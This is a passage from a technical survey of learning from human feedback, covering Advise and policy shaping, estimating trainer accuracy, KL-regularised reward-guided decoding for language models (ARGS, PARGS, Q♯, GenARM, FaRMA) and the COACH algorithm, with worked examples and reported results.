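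In the original paper, the column heading and the text both attribute control sharing's score of −2.87 to reduced consistency, but the settings printed with it are 10% frequency and 100% accuracy. The settings are probably right, since one reviewer had asked for the column to be headed "Reduced Frequency". The failure is also plausible with rare labels, because in this version of control sharing a single label handed over the choice of action completely, and its influence then fell by only 0.001 per step.

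Advise had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers gave it the true value of C in every condition but tuned the other methods only for frequent, perfect labels. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better, and they tried larger weights for action biasing. In Pac-Man, making each label worth 1,000 points improved performance when 80% of labels were correct, but seriously harmed it when 55% were. The right weight therefore depends on the trainer's accuracy, which Advise takes into account and action biasing does not.

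Adding the labels to the reward produced the same kind of loops that Knox and Stone had found with praise. When labels were rare or sometimes wrong, the Frogger agent could circle forever if a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers had to keep the value at 1. The Pac-Man agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the approaching ghost forced it to move on.

Griffith and colleagues kept all the settings the same and enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars, which gave 33,360 states. The trainer now labelled half of the actions, with 80% accuracy. Over 50,000 episodes, Advise still learned faster than Bayesian Q-learning alone, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Their influence faded long before the agent had learned the larger game, because the rate of fading had been chosen for the smaller one. Advise's parameter C did not need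 changing because it describes the trainer rather than the task.

### Estimating the trainer's accuracy

With real people, C is unknown. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong estimate when the true value was 0.8 and the trainer labelled half of the actions. An estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless. The agent learned faster with an estimate of 1.0 than with the correct value, so they recommend a slight overestimate. They also warn that overestimating can leave the agent with a worse policy, especially if labels are rare, because the agent then gets few later labels to correct a mistaken one.

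An agent can instead estimate C as it learns. Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, alternate between two steps. They calculate the probability P that an action is right, from the labels and the learner's own policy, and then update the trainer's accuracy:

C = (P × n⁺ + (1 − P) × n⁻) / (n⁺ + n⁻)

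If an action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, and P is 0.9, the new estimate of C is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2)/10 = 0.74. With several trainers, the algorithm estimates a separate C for each and multiplies their feedback policies. The method depends on the learner's own knowledge, because the estimate starts at 0.5 and stays there if the learner rates two actions equally, however many labels arrive. In the 2019 tests, the "trainers" were motion sensors and cameras, which helped a wearable device learn when to save power.

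*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) developed this into a method that keeps a probability distribution over each trainer's accuracy. In a small Pac-Man game, it compared this method with an agent that always assumed C = 0.8, using simulated trainers whose true accuracy was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent with the fixed assumption did best when the assumption was correct and poorly otherwise, while the estimating agent did well in all four cases. A trainer with 20% accuracy is as informative as one with 80%, provided the agent learns that β should be −1.39 instead of 1.39.

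The full method also requests labels for the most uncertain actions. It was tested on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, again with programs as the trainers. A virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range for 61% of the training period without labels, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 89% with labels on uncertain ones.

### When mistakes repeat

Griffith and colleagues argue that with enough labels, and any C other than 0.5, the agent will eventually find the right action with certainty. This follows only if errors are independent. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 wrongly believes that an action is right and says so ten times. The formula multiplies the odds by 4 each time, to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of the wrong action. If all ten labels come from one mistaken belief, they provide no more evidence than a single label, and the odds should still be 4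 to 1. At million-to-one odds, a softmax learner at temperature 1 would choose the two actions equally often only if it estimated the right action's reward to be 13.9 units higher.

Cederborg and colleagues note in a footnote to their test with volunteers that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. A rating model makes this problem worse, because Ĥ(s, a) is the same number every time the agent queries it. If an algorithm added the model's output to Δ on every visit, its confidence would keep increasing without any new evidence.

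Language models that give advice have the same weakness, because repeated calls with the same prompt tend to reproduce one error (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026, *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*). The paper tested two small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as advisers in a simple navigation game. An agent that never asked for advice had an average return of 0.093, and one that followed advice at nearly every step had about 0.056. A third agent, which asked only when it expected the answer to help enough to justify the call, reached 0.122 with the smaller model and made about 75 calls instead of 3,400. Most of the gain probably came from asking rarely, since an agent that made the same number of calls early in each episode did about as well. Advice did not help on a second task, regardless of how much the agent received.

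Advise also assumes that C stays constant, which is doubtful for people. Ji and Chen found no clear relation between behaviour and ratings for most of their 50 trainers. A reviewer of Griffith and colleagues' paper raised the problem of trainers who deliberately praise improvement, for example by rewarding a rat first for approaching a chain and later only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early labels would guide exploration and that task reward would take over once the labels stopped. But Advise never discards old labels, so the learner's own evidence has to grow strong enough to outweigh them.

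### Labels from people

Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers gave Advise its first test with human labels. The researchers used the formula that allows several right actions. The volunteers' labels led to higher average scores than a program's on both boards:

| Source of labels | Easier board | Harder board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
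| Volunteers with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the program to be the better teacher, but it relied on the single-action assumption. Griffith and colleagues had altered their games to satisfy that assumption.

Treating an action that volunteers left unlabelled as "right" also raised scores, even when the volunteers had been told that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. This was partly because the recordings contained better play than random moves, and calling every action in them "right" worked better than calling every action "wrong".

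These results show that Advise can work despite the mistakes ordinary people make, but the conditions were easy. Pac-Man paused after each move, so it was clear which action a label referred to. The volunteers also watched recordings, so they had no learner to adapt to. The study did not test action biasing with the same labels, so it cannot show that multiplying is the better way to use them.

### A network in place of counts

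Advise counts labels separately for each state and action, so a label has no effect on any other state-action pair. A robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly all its counts would be zero. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) describes Deep Policy Shaping, which replaces the counts with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs, for each action, the probability y that the action is right.

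The training loss allows for wrong labels. If an action is right with probability y, a trainer with accuracy C will call it "right" with probability

P("right") = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

The loss is −log P("right") for a "right" label and −log(1 − P("right")) for a "wrong" label. If the network gives an action a 1% chance of being right (y = 0.01) and the trainer then approves it, the ordinary loss, −log y, is 4.6. With C = 0.8, the loss is 1.6 because the label could easily be a mistake, so a single surprising label changes the network less.

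The network can still fit the errors in its training labels, so Wei and colleagues also limit its influence by keeping every output within a band around 0.5 that narrows over time. When the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, an output of 0.95 counts as 0.6. Once the band has closed, all actions score 0.5 and the product equals the learner's own policy. This is annealing, so someone again has to choose the fading rate.

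Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A program gave about 1,000 labels, of which 100%, 75% or 60% were correct. They compared it with DQN-TAMER, the deep version of action biasing, both across 100 randomly chosen settings and, in the longer workshop version, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, with the best of ten settings for each method. The table shows the difference in total reward from deep Q-learning without labels:

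| Labels correct | Deep Policy Shaping, random settings | DQN-TAMER, random settings | Deep Policy Shaping, best settings | DQN-TAMER, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

Results with random settings are a better guide to practice, because few people would label thousands of actions just to tune an algorithm. With these settings, Deep Policy Shaping was significantly better than learning without labels only when every label was correct. When 60% of labels were correct, DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than learning without labels, but Deep Policy Shaping was not. With the best settings and 60% correct labels, DQN-TAMER performed slightly better than Deep Policy Shaping, but the difference was not significant. The experiment satisfied Advise's assumptions about errors, because the researchers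 used no human trainers, reversed labels at random and gave the method the true value of C.

### Advice that comes with its own uncertainty

A single C treats all of a trainer's labels as equally reliable, but people are surer of some judgements than others. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, describe each piece of advice by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that an action is good, disbelief d and uncertainty u. They combine the advice with the agent's policy before learning starts. If the agent currently takes the action with probability p, their rule simplifies to

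new odds = p/(1 − p) × (b + u)/(d + u)

The algorithm then rescales the probabilities in each state. Like Advise, the rule multiplies the odds by a factor based on trust in the advice. For entirely positive advice, d is 0 and the factor is 1/u, which is also the factor for one "right" label from a trainer with C = 1/(1 + u).

The method was tested on a 12 × 12 grid where the agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each successful crossing over 10,000 episodes. One of the researchers, who could see the whole map, gave advice on 10% or 5% of the squares. Without advice, agents averaged 698 points.

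| Uncertainty u | Equivalent C | Points, advice on 10% of squares | Points, advice on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The gains were statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4, but not at 0.6 or above. A little early advice can help a great deal when rewards are this rare. However, the researchers set the uncertainty themselves, and the adviser knew the map at every uncertainty level. The experiment therefore measures how much benefit the agent loses by discounting good advice, but it doesn't test whether discounting protects the agent from bad advice.

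In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) tested that protection with simulated advisers of varying quality. Each adviser suggests action a with probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)), so it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. At λ = 0 its suggestions are random, and at high λ they are nearly always the best action. The agent starts with a probability for each of five values of λ and updates these probabilities as it compares suggestions with its own observations.

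In a task where a rover looks for valuable rocks, the agent averaged 21.6 points without advice. An agent that had a poor adviser (λ = 1) but assumed a good one (λ = 5) averaged 15.0. An agent that learned the adviser's quality averaged 23.6, as high as one that knew it from the start. When the adviser's quality could change, assuming a 5% chance of a change at every step helped, because the agent then lost trust faster when the advice got worse. In a pursuit game where the agent had to ask for each suggestion, the agent that learned the adviser's quality soon stopped consulting a random adviser. It asked 0.33 times per round, compared with 21.6 times for an agent that assumed λ = 5. These agents had an advantage over most learners because the researchers had calculated the action values beforehand from a complete model of each task.

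## Exponential weighting of a language model's next token

Griffith and colleagues multiply each action's probability by an exponential to account for mistakes in a trainer's labels. The same multiplication also solves the problem of raising a learned score as far as possible while staying close to a policy that already works. This matters most for language models, because a model optimized only for the score could soon stop writing normal text.

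### The best policy close to a reference

Researchers call the starting policy the reference policy, π_ref, and usually measure the distance from it by the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))

This is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often takes actions that π_ref rarely takes. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

Σₐ π(a | s) Ĥ(s, a) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

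A large β gives the score more influence relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference. Many papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is the inverse of this one.

The probabilities have to add up to one. The derivation adds a constant λ for this condition and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

Ĥ(s, a) − (1/β)[log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + 1] + λ = 0

Only Ĥ and the logarithm differ between actions, so the logarithm must equal βĤ(s, a) plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

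π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(βĤ(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a | s) exp(βĤ(s, a)) over all actions. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, includes this derivation and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does equally well.

At the robot's junction, the reference probabilities are 0.50, 0.275 and 0.225, and the predicted ratings are −0.5, 1.0 and 0.0. With β = 1, the three factors are 0.61, 2.72 and 1. The table compares the result with two alternatives:

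| Policy | Left | Ahead | Right | Expected score | KL divergence | Score minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Exponential weighting | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.467 | 0.224 | 0.243 |
| Always ahead | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.292 | −0.292 |

As with Advise, action biasing gives the same probabilities if the robot chooses by a softmax at temperature 1. The totals Q + Ĥ are 0.5, 1.4 and 0.2, and their softmax is 0.24, 0.59 and 0.18. The KL derivation is therefore a second justification for action biasing, if the robot's own softmax policy is worth staying close to.

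### Decoding with a reward model

A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can apply the formula while the model writes, without changing the model's parameters. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, set out the loop for one token:

1. The program runs the language model on the text so far and keeps the k most probable next tokens.
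2. It appends each candidate to the text in turn, and a reward model scores each result.
3. It adds β × score to each candidate's log probability.
4. It converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax, draws one token and starts again.

If three candidate tokens had the junction's probabilities and scores, their log probabilities would be −0.69, −1.29 and −1.49. Adding the scores gives −1.19, −0.29 and −1.49, and the softmax of these totals is again 0.24, 0.59 and 0.18.

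Keeping only the top k candidates saves computation but excludes any good token outside them. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this dependence on the base model's candidates a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods. The weight β also affects the results. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test with 10 candidates, the average score rose from about zero at β = 0.5 to 3.88 at β = 2, then fell to 2.65 at β = 2.5.

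Three early methods use this rule with different scorers. Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) trains a scorer for unfinished text to imitate a reward model for finished responses. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a scorer to predict the average reward the base model would receive if it finished the text itself. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model directly to unfinished text, without extra training.

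Mudgal and colleagues also tried working with blocks of text instead of single tokens. Their program draws several candidate blocks, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. It needed up to ten times fewer samples to match the reward from choosing among complete responses, though picking the highest score also favours blocks that the scorer overrates.

The token rule has hardly changed since, and most of the progress has been in the scorer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the rule in the same form and concentrates on calibrating the trade-off between reward and safety.

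### Scores for unfinished text

Reward models usually learn from pairs of finished responses in which a person has marked the better one. Rashid and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a model trained this way can give an unfinished response any score. The score of a finished response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and the training data constrain only that sum.

Suppose a ten-token response should score 5. One reward model might add 0.5 with each token, while another stays at 0 for nine tokens and adds 5 with the last. Both fit the data equally well, but with the second, the program adds zero to every candidate's log probability for the first nine tokens and so samples them as the unguided language model would.

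The theorem concerns what training permits, but a real network may still generalise sensibly to unfinished text. To check, Rashid and colleagues asked two people to judge 40 pairs of summaries, ten complete and ten cut off at each of 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. For the incomplete pairs, the judges chose the summary that looked more promising. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. With so few pairs, and ties left out, this is only weak evidence that the theorem matters in practice.

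Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on the beginnings of responses as well as finished responses. If a person preferred response A to response B, the model is trained to treat the first i tokens of A as better than the first i tokens of B, for each length i in the training sample. A single label can be wrong, since a bad response may start well. With unlimited data, however, the difference between two beginnings' scores reflects how often responses that start the first way beat responses that start the second way.

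PARGS still does not produce the policy that the KL formula defines for finished responses. For each length i, its scores define a different best policy for writing texts of i tokens. Theorem 3 shows that the probability of the next token is proportional to a ratio of two of these policies:

π(next token) ∝ π_i(first i tokens) / π_{i−1}(first i − 1 tokens)

The ratio would be an ordinary next-token probability if its numerator and denominator used the same policy. But the policy for six-token texts generally distributes its first five tokens differently from the policy for five-token texts, so PARGS follows no single optimal policy. Calculating the exact next-token probabilities would require a sum over every possible continuation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch because the computation PARGS needs grows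 only in proportion to the length of the text.

They tested PARGS on summaries, dialogue and general instructions, with 100 prompts each, and used a separate reward model to judge the results. In the comparison, DPO is a method that trains the language model itself on preference pairs:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
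| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 complete responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS was significantly better than ARGS on summaries and instructions, but not on dialogue. ARGS beat unguided sampling on all three tasks, so its scores for unfinished text cannot have been entirely arbitrary. On two of the tasks, generating ten responses and keeping the best did much better than any guided method.

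Generating ten responses adds nine times the computation of generating one. PARGS runs the reward model ten times per token, which added 4.3 times the language model's own computation in the summary test and 0.47 times in the dialogue test, where the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the language model.

### Averaging over continuations

The KL formula applied to whole responses fixes the correct next-token probabilities. If r(y) is the score of a finished response y, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(βr(y)). Adding this up over every response that begins with the text s and continues with token a gives

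π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × E[exp(βr(y)) | s, a]

The average E is taken over the responses that the reference model would write after a. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in Theorem 2.2 of *Q♯* for any task in which an action fully determines the next state. As *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, applying the penalty to each token is equivalent to applying it to the whole response when there is no discounting.

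The correct score for an unfinished text is therefore (1/β) log E[exp(βr(y))], which researchers call its soft value. It differs from the mean score whenever the outcome is uncertain. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely. The first always leads to a score of 1, while the second leads to 3 or 0 with equal chance. At β = 1, the first token has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, and the second has a weight of (e³ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 10.54:

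| How the second token is scored | Its score | Probability of the first token | Probability of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Soft value | 2.36 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best outcome | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The mean is too low because the program also guides the later tokens. After the second token, the unguided model reaches the score of 3 only half the time, but the guided model reaches it 95% of the time. The expected score minus the KL divergence is 1.89 with the soft value and 1.81 with the mean.

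The gap between the soft value and the mean grows with β. At β = 0.1, the second token's soft value is 1.61, close to the mean, and at β = 10 it is 2.93, close to the best outcome. Weighting by the mean is therefore a reasonable approximation only when guidance is light.

Controlled decoding uses the mean. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for their objective, which assumes that the base model finishes the text unguided after the next token. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than one for whole responses.

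Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, instead score a response's beginning by its best possible ending. They object to controlled decoding with an example in which one beginning leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance and another always leads to 4. The mean rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours the second beginning, although only the first can lead to the best response. They conclude that the score should not depend on the base model.

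The example is a fair criticism of the mean, but the conclusion goes too far if the aim is to stay close to the reference. The soft value also favours the first beginning at any β above about 0.34, and unlike a score based only on the best ending, it accounts for how unlikely the reference model is to generate that ending.

### Learning the soft value

A program could estimate the soft value by sampling complete responses from the reference model and averaging exp(βr). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) makes this estimate once per prompt, but repeating it for every candidate token would take a lot of computation. The average is also unreliable when successes are rare. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one branch always receives a reward of 0.1, while the other receives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. At β = 10, the correct weights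 are about 2.7 and 1,102, but there is a 36% chance that 20 samples from the second branch would include no successes, and its estimated weight would then be 1.

Zhou and colleagues instead train a model to predict the whole distribution of final scores. For mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the model only has to predict the probability p of a right answer. The weight of a token is then

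p exp(β) + (1 − p)

To collect training data, Q♯ writes part of a solution with guidance, switches to the unguided model at a random point, and records whether the answer is right. It then retrains the scorer and repeats the process once. The scorer therefore learns from guided text as well as ordinary output.

They tested Q♯ with a scorer of 1 billion parameters that guided two language models of 8 billion, at β = 10. GSM8K contains primary school problems and MATH contains competition problems. The KL columns show how far each method moved from the unguided model:

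| Model and test | Unguided accuracy | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ gained at most 2.2 points over controlled decoding, but it stayed much closer to the original model. The difference between their formulas may explain why. If two tokens lead to the right answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the correct formula at β = 10 favours the first by a factor of 3, while weighting by the mean favours it by a factor of 403. On hard problems, weighting by the mean favours the better token too little. For probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, it gives a factor of 1.09, while the correct factor is 9.6.

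Q♯ also gathers data differently and fits its scorer with a different loss, so the formula accounts for only part of the improvement. A second round of data collection alone added about one point in validation tests. The same small scorer also raised the MATH score of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 60.6% to 63.1%. These scores came from checking answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with a model of people's judgements.

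The soft value matters for training as well as decoding. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a token-by-token training target matches the whole-response optimum only if it uses the soft value of every partial response, which scores for finished responses do not provide.

### One scoring call per token

Scoring ten candidates separately makes the reward model the main cost unless it is very small. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid this by using a second language model as the reward model. It defines the score of a response as the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a single run scores every possible next token. The combined rule is

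π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × π_r(a | s)^β

where π_r is the second model's next-token probability. Xu and colleagues train π_r on ordinary comparisons of finished responses, and prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that does not affect the best policy.

The proof covers whole responses, but the program rescales the probabilities at every token, which can change the result. In the example with scores of 1, 3 and 0, converting the scores to this form and sampling one token at a time at β = 1 gives the first two tokens probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89 instead of the correct 0.20 and 0.80. The second model has no information about how likely the reference model is to write each continuation. *UniARM* (2026) extends this type of reward model to several goals at once, such as being helpful and harmless.

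FaRMA, the method in Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, also scores the whole vocabulary in one run. Its training alternates between comparing finished responses and making each beginning's score match that of its best next token, which carries the score of the best ending back to the start. They tested it on 100 summaries with a language model and a reward model of 1 billion parameters each. CARDS calls the reward model less often than once per token, and PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model itself:

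| Method | Average score | Model runs per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | 0.98 | – | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 663 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 657 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 642 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 338 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 107 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | – | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | – | 2 |

FaRMA needs two model runs per token, while ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding need eleven. On summaries, it matched the trained models without changing the language model. On 50 dialogue prompts, it scored 1.80, compared with 1.73 for DPO and 1.92 for both CARDS and PPO, but the standard errors of almost 0.2 are too large to rank them. With a reward model half the size of the language model, FaRMA scored 1.41, compared with 1.18 for unguided sampling. Scoring by the best ending can therefore work well in practice, even though it is not the KL optimum.

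Guidance also takes a lot of computation in diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in any order. *FastGuide* (2026) reduces this computation by calculating the guidance once for several tokens, while still rerunning the language model after each one.

### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

Many tokens need no guidance because the language model is already nearly certain what comes next. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply the score only where the next-token probabilities have high entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

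entropy = −Σₐ π_ref(a | s) log π_ref(a | s)

With natural logarithms, the junction's probabilities have an entropy of 1.04, and a 90:10 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33. A threshold of around 1.0 worked best across the models that Hu and colleagues tested.

They first compared scorers while guiding every token of Qwen3-1.7B, with an independent reward model as the judge. One test used harmful requests and the other ordinary instructions. Transfer Q* completes the text for each candidate before scoring it:

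| Scorer | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| ARGS | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Transfer Q* | −4.52 | −2.94 |
| Every beginning trained to match the final score | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Average over beginnings trained to match the final score | 16.25 | 5.53 |

ARGS made ordinary answers much worse than no guidance did, which is stronger evidence of the problem with unfinished text than the small human check. The best scorer's success is harder to explain, because its training fixes only the average score over a response's beginnings and so in principle leaves individual scores almost as free as Theorem 1 does. But Hu and colleagues found that its scores dropped where they had deliberately damaged the text, while the stricter training tended to give every token nearly the same score.

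In the main experiments, results peaked when the program guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. Guiding about 20% usually matched choosing the best of eight complete responses, with roughly a quarter of the computation. With 20–40% of tokens guided, the untuned Qwen3 models matched the officially tuned versions on most tests. The untuned Llama 3 models matched their tuned versions only on safety, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the untuned models' less fluent writing. When the program guided every token, raising β sometimes made the answers worse, but guiding fewer tokens allowed a larger β. Entropy only roughly indicates which tokens need a score, since a nearly certain token can also have serious consequences.

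### Small errors over a long text

Even an accurate scorer's small errors can accumulate and lead the program away from the correct distribution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, in which a response is acceptable if it never contains c. The correct policy chooses a and b equally often. If the scorer makes the weight of a 10% too high, the program chooses a 52.4% of the time. In 1,000 tokens it writes about 524 a's on average, while the correct policy averages 500, with a standard deviation of 16. The small error in each choice makes the two distributions over whole texts clearly different.

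A delayed score can be worse. If the score reflects a token's quality only after the next token is added, all candidates receive the same score and the program samples as if it had no guidance.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the program delete tokens. At each step, it can add a token, with a weight equal to the reference probability times the estimated value of the extended text, or remove the last token, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text. These values are averages of exp(βr), so they can be used directly as weights. The program is more likely to delete a token when the possible extensions have low values compared with the current text. If the scores of finished responses are exact and the other values are within a constant factor of the truth, the program eventually samples from the correct distribution, however long the text.

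The guarantee takes a lot of computation, because the number of steps grows at least with the square of the length. In an experiment with a small language model that wrote test cases for Python code, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70. It made no clear difference to the distribution of data types or to the share of distinct outputs.

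## Weighting the learning update by the learned score

When a reward model guides a language model token by token, the language model returns to its old behaviour once the guidance stops. For a lasting effect, the score has to change the policy's parameters, which it can do by setting how far and in which direction each experience moves them.

### The number attached to each action

After each action, a policy-gradient method updates the policy's parameters θ by

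θ ← θ + α g ∇ log π(a | s)

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable, α is the learning rate, and g is the weight given to the action. A positive g makes the action more probable, a negative g makes it less probable, and doubling g doubles the change to the parameters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, g is the return that followed the action.

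If the robot at the junction has a softmax policy with one adjustable preference per action, the update after it takes action a changes the preference for a by αg(1 − π(a | s)) and the preference for each other action b by −αgπ(b | s). If the robot goes ahead with g = 1 and α = 0.1, its preferences for left, ahead and right change by −0.05, 0.0725 and −0.0225, which raises the probability of going ahead from 0.275 to 0.298. With g = −1, that probability would fall to 0.253.

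Subtracting the same number from g for every action in a state does not change the average update, because the action probabilities must add up to one. The advantage Q − V can therefore replace the return, which usually makes the updates less noisy.

### The person's rating in place of the advantage

Most algorithms that use the advantage estimate it with a second learned function, called a critic. In the virtual dog study, people's ratings appeared to resemble advantages, so MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, an algorithm that sets g to the rating h and has no critic. If the ratings equal the advantages of the current policy, the rule converges to a local optimum of the expected return.

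The real-time version also deals with late and infrequent ratings. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It draws an action from the policy and adds up any ratings the trainer gives during the step.
2. It looks up the state and action from d steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
3. It updates a running total of gradients, called an eligibility trace: e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), using that earlier state and action.
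4. It changes the policy by θ ← θ + αhe.

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old decisions fade from the trace. One press therefore affects a series of recent decisions, and giving no feedback changes nothing. The program can keep several traces with different values of λ and let the trainer choose between them.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that gave ratings of −1, +1 or +4. They set the feedback delay to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. For ratings of −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so a decision's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so a decision made a minute earlier still received 83% as much credit as the latest one.

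The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time to check them. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rated the whole approach +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another that combined separate lessons. The trial had one expert trainer and no performance measurements. The robot used a variant that changes action preferences directly, so the trial did not test the exact update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues analysed.

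### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends COACH to an agent that sees only the Minecraft screen. Like Warnell and colleagues' method, it uses the ratings to train only a small network on top of a pretrained autoencoder.

The program stores each rating with up to ten steps that led to it, and reuses these windows in later updates. Since the policy has changed by then, the program multiplies each stored gradient by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. This ratio corrects for the change in how often the agent takes the action, but not for the trainer having rated it relative to the agent's earlier behavior. If a trainer praised a mediocre action as an improvement, the program may continue to reinforce that action after the agent has learned a better one.

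Arumugam and colleagues found that the original COACH sometimes became locked into repeating one action, whatever ratings it received. One possible explanation is that the update formula barely lowers the preference for an action that is already very probable. If an action has probability 0.99 and gets a rating of −1, its preference falls by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.1. Deep COACH adds a strong entropy bonus, which keeps the probabilities close together, so a few ratings can change which action is most probable. The agent takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, which makes its behaviour easier for a trainer to follow. However, the theory behind the correction for old data assumes random draws.

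Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 ratings. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but kept stopping on patrol, and COACH with a linear policy learned neither task reliably. The first task had only five trials and the second only three, and the trainers knew how the algorithms worked.

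### When the rule converges

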